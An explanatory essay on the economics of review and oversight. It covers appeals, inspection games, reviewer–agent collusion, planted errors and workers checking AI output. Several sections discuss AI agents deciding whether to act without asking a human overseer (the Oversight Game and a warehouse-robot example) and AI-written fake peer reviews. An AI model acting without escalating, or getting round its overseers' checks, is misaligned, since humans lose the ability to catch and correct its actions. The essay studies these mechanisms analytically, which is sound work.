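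It also fails when the losing party can't tell whether the decision was wrong, or when the appeal body is so erratic that appellants have similar chances whether or not the decision was wrong. Applicants also don't appeal against wrong approvals. If half of the office's 50 errors are wrong approvals, only 20 wronged people might appeal instead of 40, and the gain would fall to 8,280 minutes. SSA's compulsory checks on approved claims cover these errors.

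If the sorting works so well that only wronged people appeal, the appeal itself proves that the decision was wrong, and a judge could reverse it without opening the file. Once people expect that, everybody appeals, and an appeal no longer proves that the decision was wrong. Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, questioned whether only legitimate appeals would arise. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, traced the disagreement to his own assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. He did not think the criticism damaged his argument. A principal designing an appeal system can turn this assumption into a rule that reviewers should have to find the error in the record.

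### The threat of an appeal

Appeals can also prevent errors. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, considers a judge who knows the right decision but prefers another. Suppose the right award is $100,000, the judge would like to give the claimant $130,000, and an appeal costs each side $8,000. At $130,000 the defendant would appeal, because she would spend $8,000 to save $30,000, and the appeal court would set the award at $100,000. The judge does better by awarding $108,000, which is just low enough that nobody appeals.

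In this model, the threat of appeal works even if the judge suffers no penalty for a reversal, because an appeal would take away the extra $8,000 he wants to give. The threat also works without any appeals taking place, whereas random checks deter no one unless some are carried out. Shavell acknowledges that society may still have to pay for an appeal court to make the threat believable.

The judge stays closer to the right award when an appeal costs less. Shavell therefore concludes that the state should promise to pay the whole cost, which would require no spending because no appeals occur. This conflicts with using a fee to discourage weak appeals, because a fee of $5,000 would let the judge award up to $113,000.

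Which effect matters more depends on how well judges can predict appeals. If they are uncertain, some of their decisions will provoke appeals, the subsidies will cost money, and the process may no longer be worth its cost. Real courts hear many appeals, so the case for a full subsidy is weaker than in the basic model.

The threat of appeal also constrains officials less if only one side can appeal. An official who wants to give a benefit claimant too little must keep the shortfall within the cost of an appeal, but one who wants to give too much faces no appeal. Extra levels of appeal also weaken the constraint. With two levels that each cost $8,000, the first appeal court can deviate by $8,000, so the trial judge can award up to $116,000. If the litigants can't predict what the appeal court will do, the judge aims for the decision they expect from it, which may not be the right one.

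All of this assumes that judges want their decisions to stand. Shavell cites work by Gilat Levy in which some judges provoke appeals to show how talented they are.

### When the agent asks for review

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model escalation from an AI agent to a human overseer. At each step, the agent has an action ready and chooses whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. They designed the game this way to study agents that work where forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

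Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one situation, while everything else stays the same. If the switch benefits the agent, it does not harm the human, provided that two conditions hold:

- There is a common score such that, whenever either party changes its own policy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the score. Games with this property are *potential games*. Each party's payoff is then the common score plus a remainder that depends only on what the other party does.
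- The human's remainder does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. In other words, she gets no separate benefit from being asked.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by acting. The common score also rises by 3, so the human gains 3 plus any change in her remainder. The second condition ensures this change isn't negative. If she learned something about the work from requests that was worth 5 to her, she would lose 2 overall when the agent acted without asking, and the guarantee would fail.

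The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two parties the same payoff. The theorem is then true by definition, but it is hard to write a payoff that includes everything the human cares about. Overman and Bayati use a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe, and the agent is not penalized for harmful actions the designer leaves out.

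The guarantee weakens if the payoffs only roughly agree. When each party's payoff can differ from a shared one by up to κ at every step, a switch that benefits the agent can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight each party gives to the next step relative to the present one. If κ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 40. For comparison, the penalty for an unsafe action is 50 in one of the paper's simulations. A loss of 40 is the worst case, but small disagreements can add up over a long task.

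In that simulation, an agent crosses a grid where lava has appeared since its training. The overseer knows how to avoid lava but not where the agent is going, so she corrects it with a random safe move. After the two learned together, the agent asked and the overseer intervened on about 28% of steps, and the agent reached its goal without touching lava. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and the other as the human, on office and household tasks with software tools. The models learned to coordinate requests and interventions at risky points, but the experiment doesn't show how a real person would respond.

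### Requests that nobody believes

Both players in the Oversight Game know how the game works and what each outcome is worth. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) instead gives each player private information. For example, a warehouse robot is trying to retrieve an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors detect whether the shelf is sound, which the operator can't see. Only the operator knows how much she values safety and speed.

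For an operator who cares about safety, a retrieval is worth 430 on average from a sound shelf and −840 from a damaged one. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is damaged, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. Asking reduces the robot's payoff by 100. If she treats requests as routine and learns nothing from them, she will trust the robot whether or not it asks. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking and brings down the shelf.

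Suppose they both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. She can then infer from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that she cares about safety, but asking is worthwhile as long as that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%. Averaged over damaged and sound shelves, the understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval.

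The robot and the operator always have the same payoff. Given that she ignores requests, the robot leaves both of them better off by not asking, so its choice to act is harmless in the sense of the earlier theorem. The accident happens because neither can fix the problem alone. A shared goal is therefore not enough to make escalation work, because the reviewer also has to believe that requests are informative.

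Keeping requests rare is one way to achieve this. Suppose 5% of shelves were damaged and the robot asked about every damaged one. If it also asked about more than roughly 10% of the sound shelves, a request would no longer raise the operator's estimate of the danger enough for her to intervene. Codex users who switched off permission requests may have faced the same problem.

Tong also considers many rounds with the same kind of hazard. The operator may learn from accidents. Each retrieval from a damaged shelf has a 90% chance of dropping something, which never happens with a sound shelf, so she soon discovers the danger, but only through an accident. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore its first request. If she updates her beliefs afterwards, she will respond from the second round on. When each round counts for 10% less than the one before, asking is better than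 never asking if the robot thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that she cares about safety. Tong does not work out the best combination of asking and learning from accidents.

### What review does to the agent's effort

An agent who expects the reviewer to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole include this loss of initiative in their theory of authority. The principal and the agent each look for a good project. If the principal finds one, she imposes her favourite. If only the agent finds one, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it.

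For example, suppose the agent's favourite project is worth 0.8 to him, and the effort of finding it with probability e lowers his utility by e²/2. If the principal never investigates, he chooses e = 80%. If she finds a project herself half the time, his effort is wasted half the time, and he reduces e to 40%. The chance that at least one of them finds a project falls from 80% to 70%.

Whether she loses by investigating depends on how similar their tastes are. Suppose her favourite is worth 1 to her. If his favourite is worth 0.9 to her, investigating lowers her expected payoff from 0.72 to 0.68, even before counting her time. If it is worth only 0.5 to her, investigating raises her expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.60. When they mostly agree, she would like to promise not to investigate, but he may not believe her. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal can make the promise credible by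 taking on more subordinates than she has time to supervise.

Review can also draw effort toward the wrong tasks. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models a government agency that writes a regulation and an overseer who can only accept or veto it. The overseer represents the courts or the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major US regulations for the White House. She can't judge quality directly. She sees some of the agency's work, such as its cost-benefit analysis, but doesn't see other work, such as informal consultation.

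Suppose a units of either kind of work take the agency a units of effort and add 2√a to the quality of the regulation. With no overseer, the agency does 1 unit of each, for a quality of 4. If an overseer vetoes anything below 6, the agency still does 1 unit of hidden work, because more of it can't persuade her, and raises the visible work to 4 units. It reaches the required quality with 5 units of effort, although doing 2.25 units of each kind of work would have taken only 4.5.

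In this example, oversight improves the regulation, but the agency does too much visible work and too little hidden work for the quality it achieves. The agency still does at least as much hidden work as it did without an overseer, because the two kinds of work contribute separately to quality. If a longer cost-benefit analysis made consultation less useful, the agency would consult less than before oversight.

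The waste can also stop a worthwhile regulation. The agency's net benefit from regulating is 6 − 5 = 1, but it would be 1.5 with the cheaper mix. If the status quo is worth 1.2 to the agency, it won't regulate, even though the cheaper mix would satisfy the overseer and leave the agency better off. The agency would therefore like the overseer to see more of its work, so Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that forcing agencies to disclose more is unlikely to help. They recommend making disclosure cheaper, or giving the overseer enough expertise to judge what is now hidden from her.

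The value of a veto also depends on whether the agency's problem is too little effort or the wrong goals. If the agency shares society's goals but works too little, an overseer who is more hostile to regulation than society is can improve welfare by demanding more effort, as long as she doesn't demand so much that the agency gives up. If the agency works hard for the wrong goals, more effort doesn't solve the problem. Oversight then helps only when it stops the agency from regulating, and the principal could do at least as well by either banning the regulation or removing the overseer.

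## Incentives for the reviewer

Suppose an agent is wrong 1% of the time, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of his errors and never spoils a correct decision. In a batch of 100 decisions, she has a 45% chance of finding nothing to change. A lazy reviewer who approves the batch unread also changes nothing, so the principal can't tell the two apart on those batches. If the agent were wrong once in 1,000 decisions, they would look the same on 92% of batches.

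A principal who wants careful reviews therefore has to reward something other than the reviewer's word that she looked.

### Paying for catches, agreement or results

The table shows three ways to review the 1,000 decisions of the running example, in which the agent is wrong 50 times.

| | Careful review | Approve everything | Reverse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 0 | 50 |
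| Agreement with the agent | 94.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Final decisions that are right | 97.1% | 95% | 5% |
| Reviewer's time | 8,000 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |

A reviewer earns most by reversing every decision if the office pays her for each error she catches and doesn't penalize false alarms, and by approving every decision if it pays her for agreeing with the agent. An auditor chosen and paid by the audited firm has a similar reason to agree with the firm, which is why a field trial described later changed how auditors were paid.

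Paying for right final decisions favours the careful reviewer, but only slightly. Her 8,000 minutes of work produce 21 more right decisions than approving everything would, so careful review is worthwhile to her only if the bonus for each right decision is worth at least 381 minutes of her time. Someone also has to establish the right answer in every case, and an office that could do that easily wouldn't need the review.

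Another problem with paying both parties for results is that each can rely on the other. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each receive a bonus for every right final decision, and each values that bonus as much as 100 minutes of their own time. By spending 8 extra minutes, the agent can cut his error rate from 25% to 5%. By spending 8 minutes, the reviewer can catch 80% of the remaining errors without making any right decisions wrong. If the agent is careful, the reviewer's check raises the chance of a right decision by only 4 percentage points, which is worth 4 minutes to her, so she skips it. If he is careless, the check is worth 20 minutes to her, so she does it. The agent reasons in the same way about her.

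In equilibrium, only the agent or the reviewer takes care, not both. The final error rate is 5%, although it would be 1% if both took care. The office can get both to take care by doubling each bonus, but it then pays twice as much for every right decision, including the many that would have been right anyway.

### Why a principal might not check the work herself

A principal could avoid some of these problems by doing the checks herself. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) shows that she may still gain by hiring a supervisor, even one who is no better at checking than she is. In the model, whoever checks learns the result privately, and nobody can commit to checking.

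Suppose a principal promises the agent a bonus of 100 if her check shows that he worked carefully. Once he has done the work, she can save the 100 by claiming that she found no evidence of it, or by not looking. He expects this, so he doesn't work carefully. A separate reviewer doesn't pay the bonus and so has no such reason to hide good work. Delegating the check therefore makes the principal's wage promises credible, which Strausz calls the *commitment effect*.

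He also identifies an *incentive effect*, which is that the principal can regulate incentives better through a supervisor. The inspection game gives a rough idea of why. In that game, compliance depends on how much the reviewer gains by catching a violation. If the principal checks for herself, her gain is the value of the harm she prevents, which she can't change. If she hires a reviewer, she can choose the reward for catching a violation.

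The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz suggested in 1972 that the person who monitors a team should own the business, because an owner profits from good monitoring. Strausz's commitment effect is an argument against this. That argument is weaker when the parties deal with each other for years, because an agent whom the owner has cheated once can stop working.

Delegation can also help a government that can't commit to the details of its tax audits. *Delegation as Commitment* considers a government that can commit only to totals the public can observe, not to how it divides the audit budget among taxpayers. If it delegates the audits to a manager and rewards him based on those totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to everything. It can't do as well by running the audits itself and promising to meet the same totals.

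### When the reviewer and the agent make a deal

A reviewer is also someone the agent can bribe. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, built a theory of organisations around this problem, arguing that coalitions between members may greatly reduce both supervision and communication.

In the inspection game's example, an agent loses 5 when the reviewer reports that he cut corners. He would therefore pay the reviewer up to 5 to keep quiet, so the principal has to offer her at least 5 per report to outbid him. Doubling the penalty to 10 doubles both the largest bribe he would pay and the reward the principal has to offer. The advice to combine harsh penalties with rare checks is therefore less attractive when the agent and reviewer can collude. If the penalty is a fine, the principal can give it to the reviewer at no cost to herself, but she is then back to paying the reviewer for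 catches.

The reviewer and the agent may also make a deal before she checks his work. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport what the reviewer found from an agreement that she won't look. They find that the principal can ignore the second kind when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information.

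The cost of collusion between the agent and the reviewer depends on what counts as evidence. If the agent is paid only when the reviewer produces proof that he did the work, the two gain nothing by hiding that proof, because he would lose his pay. They could gain only by forging proof of work he hadn't done. Kessler (2000), in *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships*, similarly finds that collusion adds a cost only if the parties can falsify the evidence. A dated photograph of a repaired part is better evidence than a signature saying that someone inspected it, because the photograph is harder to forge.

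An agent can threaten a reviewer instead of paying her. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a principal who has to draw conclusions from a monitor's unverifiable reports. If the principal investigates only after a complaint, the agent can infer from any investigation that the monitor has complained. If the principal also starts some investigations at random, the agent cannot be sure that a complaint prompted any particular one.

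### An occasional outsider

Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée proposed in 1993 that a firm add an external auditor to its internal one. According to Will's *External vs Internal Monitors* (1998), the external auditor's purpose in their model is to make sure that the internal auditor is independent. The external auditor supplements the internal auditor's work rather than replacing it.

An honest outsider may be too expensive to use every time, but even occasional checks can deter the agent and the reviewer from colluding. Suppose the two together gain 5 by hiding a cut corner, and an outsider re-examines a random 10% of the decisions that the reviewer passed. If the outsider always finds what they hid, colluding isn't worthwhile as long as they would lose more than 50 between them when caught. If each outside audit costs 3, the checks add only 0.3 to the average cost of a decision. A different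 outsider should take over from time to time, because one who visits the same office every month could start colluding too.

An insider is sometimes a better monitor than an outsider. In Will's model, a firm can have either an employee or an independent consultant find out whether it needs restructuring. The employee is the better choice if restructuring a troubled firm would help him, for example because customers' tastes have changed and the firm may otherwise close. He then wants to know the truth and needs less extra pay to look for it. The consultant is the better choice if the trouble is overstaffing, since the employee may prefer not to find it. But if the monitor can misreport what he learned, the employee is always at least as good a choice as the consultant.

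Adding more layers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because someone has to watch the outsider too. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of guardians who monitor one another, have no ethical motives, and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours. It finds that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

### Planting errors

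*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) offers a way to end the chain. Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he can make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

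In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report to make. Ann doesn't need a second person to check Bob, because she already knows whether she took money.

The deal is less reliable if the waiters steal too. Bob loses his wage if he reports a waiter's theft on a night when Ann took nothing. He still does best to report every mismatch as long as Ann causes more of them than the waiters do. Otherwise, Ann has to pay him more for finding her own withdrawals than for reporting a match, or investigate every mismatch he reports.

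In Rahman's formal version, Robinson monitors a worker called Friday. The owner tells Friday to work 90% of the time and shirk 10% of the time, without telling Robinson which. Robinson receives 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting that Friday worked, and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting that Friday shirked as instructed. He receives nothing for a wrong report. Monitoring earns him 2 on average but takes effort worth 1, while always giving the same answer earns him 1 on average with no effort. The two options are therefore equally good for him, and any slightly higher pay makes monitoring better.

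The owner can make the planted violations rarer, but the reward for finding one has to rise in proportion. If Friday shirks on instruction only 1% of the time, the reward is 100. The owner also loses Friday's work whenever he shirks, though Rahman notes that the owner could ask him for something harmless instead, such as socks of another colour.

The running example shows how large the bonus might be. Suppose that 2% of the files are planted, a check takes 8 minutes, and it catches 80% of errors. Each check then has a 1.6% chance of finding a planted error, so the bonus for finding one must be worth at least 8/0.016 = 500 minutes of the reviewer's time. That is more than a working day, but the office rarely pays it. Out of 1,000 files, 20 are planted and the reviewer finds 16, so her bonuses are worth 8,000 minutes, the same as the time she spent checking all 1,000 files.

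This assumes that the reviewer either does the full check or doesn't check at all. With Lijo's search curve, a reviewer whose bonus is worth 500 minutes of her time per error found would check for only 3.5 minutes and catch half of the planted errors. The bonus would have to be worth about 1,240 minutes for her to check for the full eight minutes.

The office must also penalise false alarms. Otherwise, a reviewer can flag all 1,000 files without reading them, find all 20 planted errors and collect 10,000 minutes. If the office fines her 12 minutes each time she flags a correct decision, flagging everything leaves her with a net loss of about 900 minutes. A careful reviewer also flags about 19 correct decisions by mistake, so the bonus has to rise from 500 to about 514 minutes to cover her fines. To identify false alarms, the office can have somebody examine the flagged files, or it can mix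 in files it already knows to be correct and fine her more heavily for flagging those.

Planted errors quickly expose a reviewer who never checks the files. If 2% of files contain a planted error, about 150 files will include three, and a careful reviewer would miss all three less than 1% of the time.

Rahman gives many examples of organisations that use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online, employers mix images whose quality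 they already know into the tasks.

The method depends on secrecy. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, both can avoid their work and still be paid. Rahman replies that keeping quiet is also an equilibrium, but that equilibrium isn't necessarily the likely one between colleagues who talk regularly. A reviewer may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style, and the principal can plant only the kinds of error she has thought of. If the reviewer misses a planted error, someone has to remove it before it does any harm.

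### Reviewers who fake the work

A principal who can't plant errors may ask the reviewer for a written report as evidence of effort, but AI systems can now write a plausible one. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models how this affects scientific peer review. In the model, an invited reviewer can decline, read the paper, or submit an AI-written report.

Suppose a reviewer values the credit for a good report at 10 points, and the deadlines and administration that come with accepting an invitation are a burden of 3 points. The effort of reading the paper is spread evenly between 0 and 10 points across potential reviewers. If a fake report would earn no credit, the 70% whose reading effort is below 7 accept, and all of them read the paper. Once AI reports are convincing enough to earn 30% of the credit, a fake earns enough to offset the burden of accepting. The other 30% of reviewers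 then accept too and submit fakes, so the share of genuine reports suddenly drops from 100% to 70%. If a fake earns 60% of the credit, only reviewers whose reading effort is below 4 still read the paper, and 40% of reports are genuine.

The sudden drop comes from people who would previously have declined, so an editor may be pleased at first to find reviewers so easily.

In Hakobyan's model, authors benefit when fewer reviewers read the papers. Authors polish their papers to overtake one another, although the journal accepts the same number however much they polish. Polish impresses only reviewers who read, so authors put less effort into it when fewer reviewers read. However, the editor then learns less about which papers are good.

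If the editor then starts detecting and discarding fake reports, polishing becomes worthwhile again and authors are worse off. Hakobyan requires that a reform leave authors no worse off than they would be without it, so the editor can monitor only if she also accepts a larger share of papers. Before the drop in effort, her best policy was to accept fewer.

The advice to accept more papers depends on that condition, and an editor who cares only about her journal's quality could ignore the condition. The model also assumes that reviewers don't expect detection when they choose whether to read, so detection removes fake reports but deters nobody. If 40% of reports are genuine, detecting and removing half of the fakes raises the genuine share to 57%. If reviewers did expect detection, a 60% chance of being caught would be enough to make faking worse than declining in this example.

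### One person or two?

The principal could also make one person responsible for both doing and checking the work, but there are good reasons not to. Someone who misread a rule the first time will probably misread it again, and someone who cut corners won't want to uncover it.

Pay is another reason to separate the jobs. It is easy to count the files someone has decided but hard to measure how carefully he checked them. If one person does both and his pay depends on the number of files, he will neglect the checking. *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model of agents with several tasks that can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to incentives. If the jobs are separate, the employer can reward one person for working fast without drawing the other away from careful checking.

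The argument for a joint job, in which one person both decides and reviews, is that he can't rely on a colleague to catch his mistakes. In the earlier example, the agent and the reviewer each received 100 minutes for a right decision, and only one of them took care. If one person received both bonuses, the first 8 minutes of care would be worth 40 minutes to him. The 8-minute check would then be worth another 8 minutes, exactly the time it takes. This assumes that he catches 80% of his own errors, which is the weak point of joint jobs.

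Itoh (2001), in *Job Design and Incentives in Hierarchies with Team Production*, works out the trade-off for a principal who has two tasks and must give at least one to an agent. She can measure only the tasks' combined result, with some random error, and pays the agent a share of it. If she keeps a task, she and the agent divide the result, so a larger share for him leaves her with less reason to work.

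Suppose each task yields as much as the effort put into it, and effort e costs e²/2. If the result is measured exactly, an agent who does both tasks and keeps the whole result puts an effort of 1 into each, and the joint gain to the agent and the reviewer is 1. If they do one task each and split the total result equally, each puts in 0.5 and the joint gain is only 0.75. But if the result is measured with error, the agent's pay depends partly on luck, and dividing the tasks is better when the product of his risk aversion and the variance of the error exceeds 1.

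With more tasks, Itoh finds that it is best to delegate either all of them or only one, as long as doing one task makes the others neither easier nor harder. If only one is delegated, it should be the task on which effort responds least to incentives. Dividing the tasks becomes more attractive if doing one makes another harder. The model doesn't treat checking separately, so it leaves out how review affects the value of careful work and the trouble people have seeing their own mistakes.

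When one task has to succeed before the next can start, the effort the first task takes can also determine who should do it. In *Gaining Control by Losing Control*, Kim, Rodivilov and Shin (2023) consider a principal who can raise the money for a project herself or leave that to the agent who will carry it out. Only the agent knows how costly the project will be. If raising money takes little effort, the principal should do it herself, because the agent might shirk. If it takes a lot, she should leave it to him, because once she had started, she would work too hard to fund poor projects, whereas he would make the effort only if the project was promising enough.

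A principal who separates the jobs still has to decide who reviews whom. Suppose one reviewer is strict and another lenient. If each reviews a different agent, the principal can't tell whether the agent with the worse record did worse work or just had the stricter reviewer. If both reviewers see work from both agents, she can compare the agents under the same reviewer. Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv, in *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, find that a firm should spread each reviewer across several agents when that reviewer's assessments tend to err in the same direction, and concentrate each reviewer on one agent when they tend to err in opposite directions. Spreading reviewers out also makes it harder for an agent to form a lasting deal with one of them.

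### Workers who check an AI system

People who use AI systems at work can often either do a task themselves or delegate it and review the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. If she detects an error, she redoes the task from the beginning.

In the paper's main numerical example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI system gets 65% right. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to her employer, who gives her effort only 30% of the weight she gives it. She therefore cares less about accuracy and more about her effort than her employer would like.

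The reviewer's best choice is always to do the task herself, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. A tiny difference in ability can change which of these is best. Suppose two workers would each spend effort worth 1.2 to do a task. If they checked as hard as possible, one would detect 35.1% of the AI system's errors and the other 35.9%. Under the model, the weaker checker does the task herself and gets it right 75% of the time. The stronger checker delegates, checks at about 63% of full effort, and detects only 26% of errors, which gives her a success rate of 71.8%. The employer gains 7.14 per task with the weaker checker and 6.45 with the stronger one.

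The choice to delegate is abrupt because the worker's payoff is proportional to how often she delegates. If delegating one task makes her slightly better off, so does delegating every similar task. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother in this example, because a worker whose checking skill has just passed the threshold checks very little, and she checks more as her skill increases.

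A better AI system can make the results worse. The next table describes a worker who spends effort worth 1 on a task and could detect at most 17% of errors. The other numbers come from the paper.

| AI system's accuracy | What the worker does | Tasks completed correctly | Employer's gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Does the task herself | 75% | 7.2 |
| 70% | Delegates without checking | 70% | 6.2 |
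| 80% | Delegates without checking | 80% | 8.8 |

This worker switches to delegating when the AI system reaches about 68% accuracy, but the switch leaves her employer worse off until accuracy reaches about 74%. A worker who could detect two thirds of errors at full effort would delegate and check even at 65% accuracy, and would get 81% of tasks right. Access to AI therefore widens the gap between good and poor checkers. Neither worker is careless or misinformed in this model. If workers also overestimate the AI system, more of them delegate too much.

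Huang and colleagues consider several remedies. Training people to check better often costs less than training them to work faster, although a small improvement in checking can do harm if it only persuades someone to start delegating. The employer can also pay for observable checking, which makes more workers check and narrows the range in which AI lowers quality. But workers may then favour visible effort, such as keeping a document open for ten minutes without reading it, much as the agency favours visible effort in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model.

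The sharp jumps depend on the assumption that delegating twice as often brings twice the gain. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster than the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual. Quality still falls for some of them.

Huang and colleagues use records of clinicians reading chest X-rays to illustrate how an employer could estimate the model's quantities, not to test their theory. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With the AI system's output, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI system alone did so in 36.8%. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician delegated every case and caught only 9% of the AI system's errors. But there were only 38 cases, so the clinician's results with and without the AI system differ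 by just two cases, which could easily be chance. The clinician may also have combined the AI system's opinion with an independent reading, which the model doesn't allow.

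## Experiments with people

The models above mostly treat the catch rate as fixed and assume that everyone works out the best response to everyone else. Researchers have tested both assumptions on people, mostly in laboratories and online, but also in an Indian state's pollution audits and in Swedish breast cancer screening.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In a visual-search experiment, people look at a series of cluttered pictures and say whether each one contains a target, such as a tool. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner varied how often the target appeared. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

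Some of these misses may be slips by people who have got used to pressing "no". Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let participants take back their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, found that it persisted in harder searches.

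Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists there missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. A test session differs from ordinary work in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

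In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that when targets are rare, people can still see them but need more evidence before reporting one. They therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

In the running example, if caution lowered the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 70%, the value of a review would drop from 4.2 minutes to about 1.3. But if it also cut wrongful reversals from 2% to 1.5%, the value would recover to 4.1 minutes. Caution does far more harm in cancer screening, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

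A falling catch rate also reduces the benefit of a better agent. With the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, an agent who is wrong 10% of the time leaves uncaught errors in 1.6% of decisions. If he makes a tenth as many errors, uncaught errors fall only to 0.3% of decisions, about a fifth of the earlier rate. Sorting decisions by risk becomes more attractive, because a reviewer who reads only doubtful files finds errors often enough to stay alert.

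Wolfe and colleagues found a remedy besides reminding people to be careful: short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people's standards steady during later stretches when targets were rare. Planted errors could therefore help honest reviewers as well as expose lazy ones. All of these tasks used images, though, and people reviewing contracts or computer code may respond differently.

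### Do harsher penalties deter?

According to the paradox of penalties, a harsher penalty reduces checking and leaves offending unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the general prediction that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. Players first earned money in a quiz. The computer then put them into groups of four, with two players who could steal from each other and an inspector for each. A theft gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. The penalty for being caught stealing was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points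 in another 15. About half the players had the low penalty first, and the rest the high one. Groups changed every round.

In the mixed equilibrium, raising the penalty reduces inspections from 83% to 20%, while players still steal half the time. In the experiment, players inspected less when the penalty rose, but the change was smaller than predicted. They also stole less, and the odds that a given player would steal fell by about two thirds.

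Theft may have fallen because inspectors adjusted too little to the change in penalty. If they inspect 60% of the time at the low penalty and 35% at the high one, a theft gains 1.4 points on average at the low penalty and loses 3.75 at the high one, so thieves have good reason to steal less when the penalty is high. It is still puzzling that inspectors inspected less often at the low penalty than the equilibrium requires, since players stole more than half the time, which made inspecting profitable.

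Rauhut and Junker compared the results with simulated players who misjudged what others were doing and chose partly at random. They concluded that people make both mistakes, and that punishment works because of these limits. Another explanation is that 15 rounds were too few for the players to settle. The groups also changed every round, so the experiment could not test Bianco's objection about repeated encounters.

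*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking rules with bonuses for complying. In the experiment, a worker chose high or low effort while an employer decided whether to inspect. Standard theory makes the odd prediction that fines deter shirking but bonuses encourage it. If the employer collects the fines, she gains more from catching a shirker, so workers have to be more careful. If she pays the bonuses, inspecting a worker who chose high effort costs her more, so she inspects less and workers shirk more.

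Fines did deter shirking, but bonuses failed to make people work harder. *Bankers, beware*, a briefing by the researchers Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. Workers earned less with fines than without them, so an employer who introduces fines may have trouble keeping staff who are free to leave. The deterrent effect of fines does not contradict Tsebelis, because a fine that goes to the inspector changes her incentives as well as the worker's.

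### Two officials and a bribe

The four-eyes rule gives each of two people a veto. If each official goes along with a corrupt deal a quarter of the time, two who decide independently should both go along about 6% of the time.

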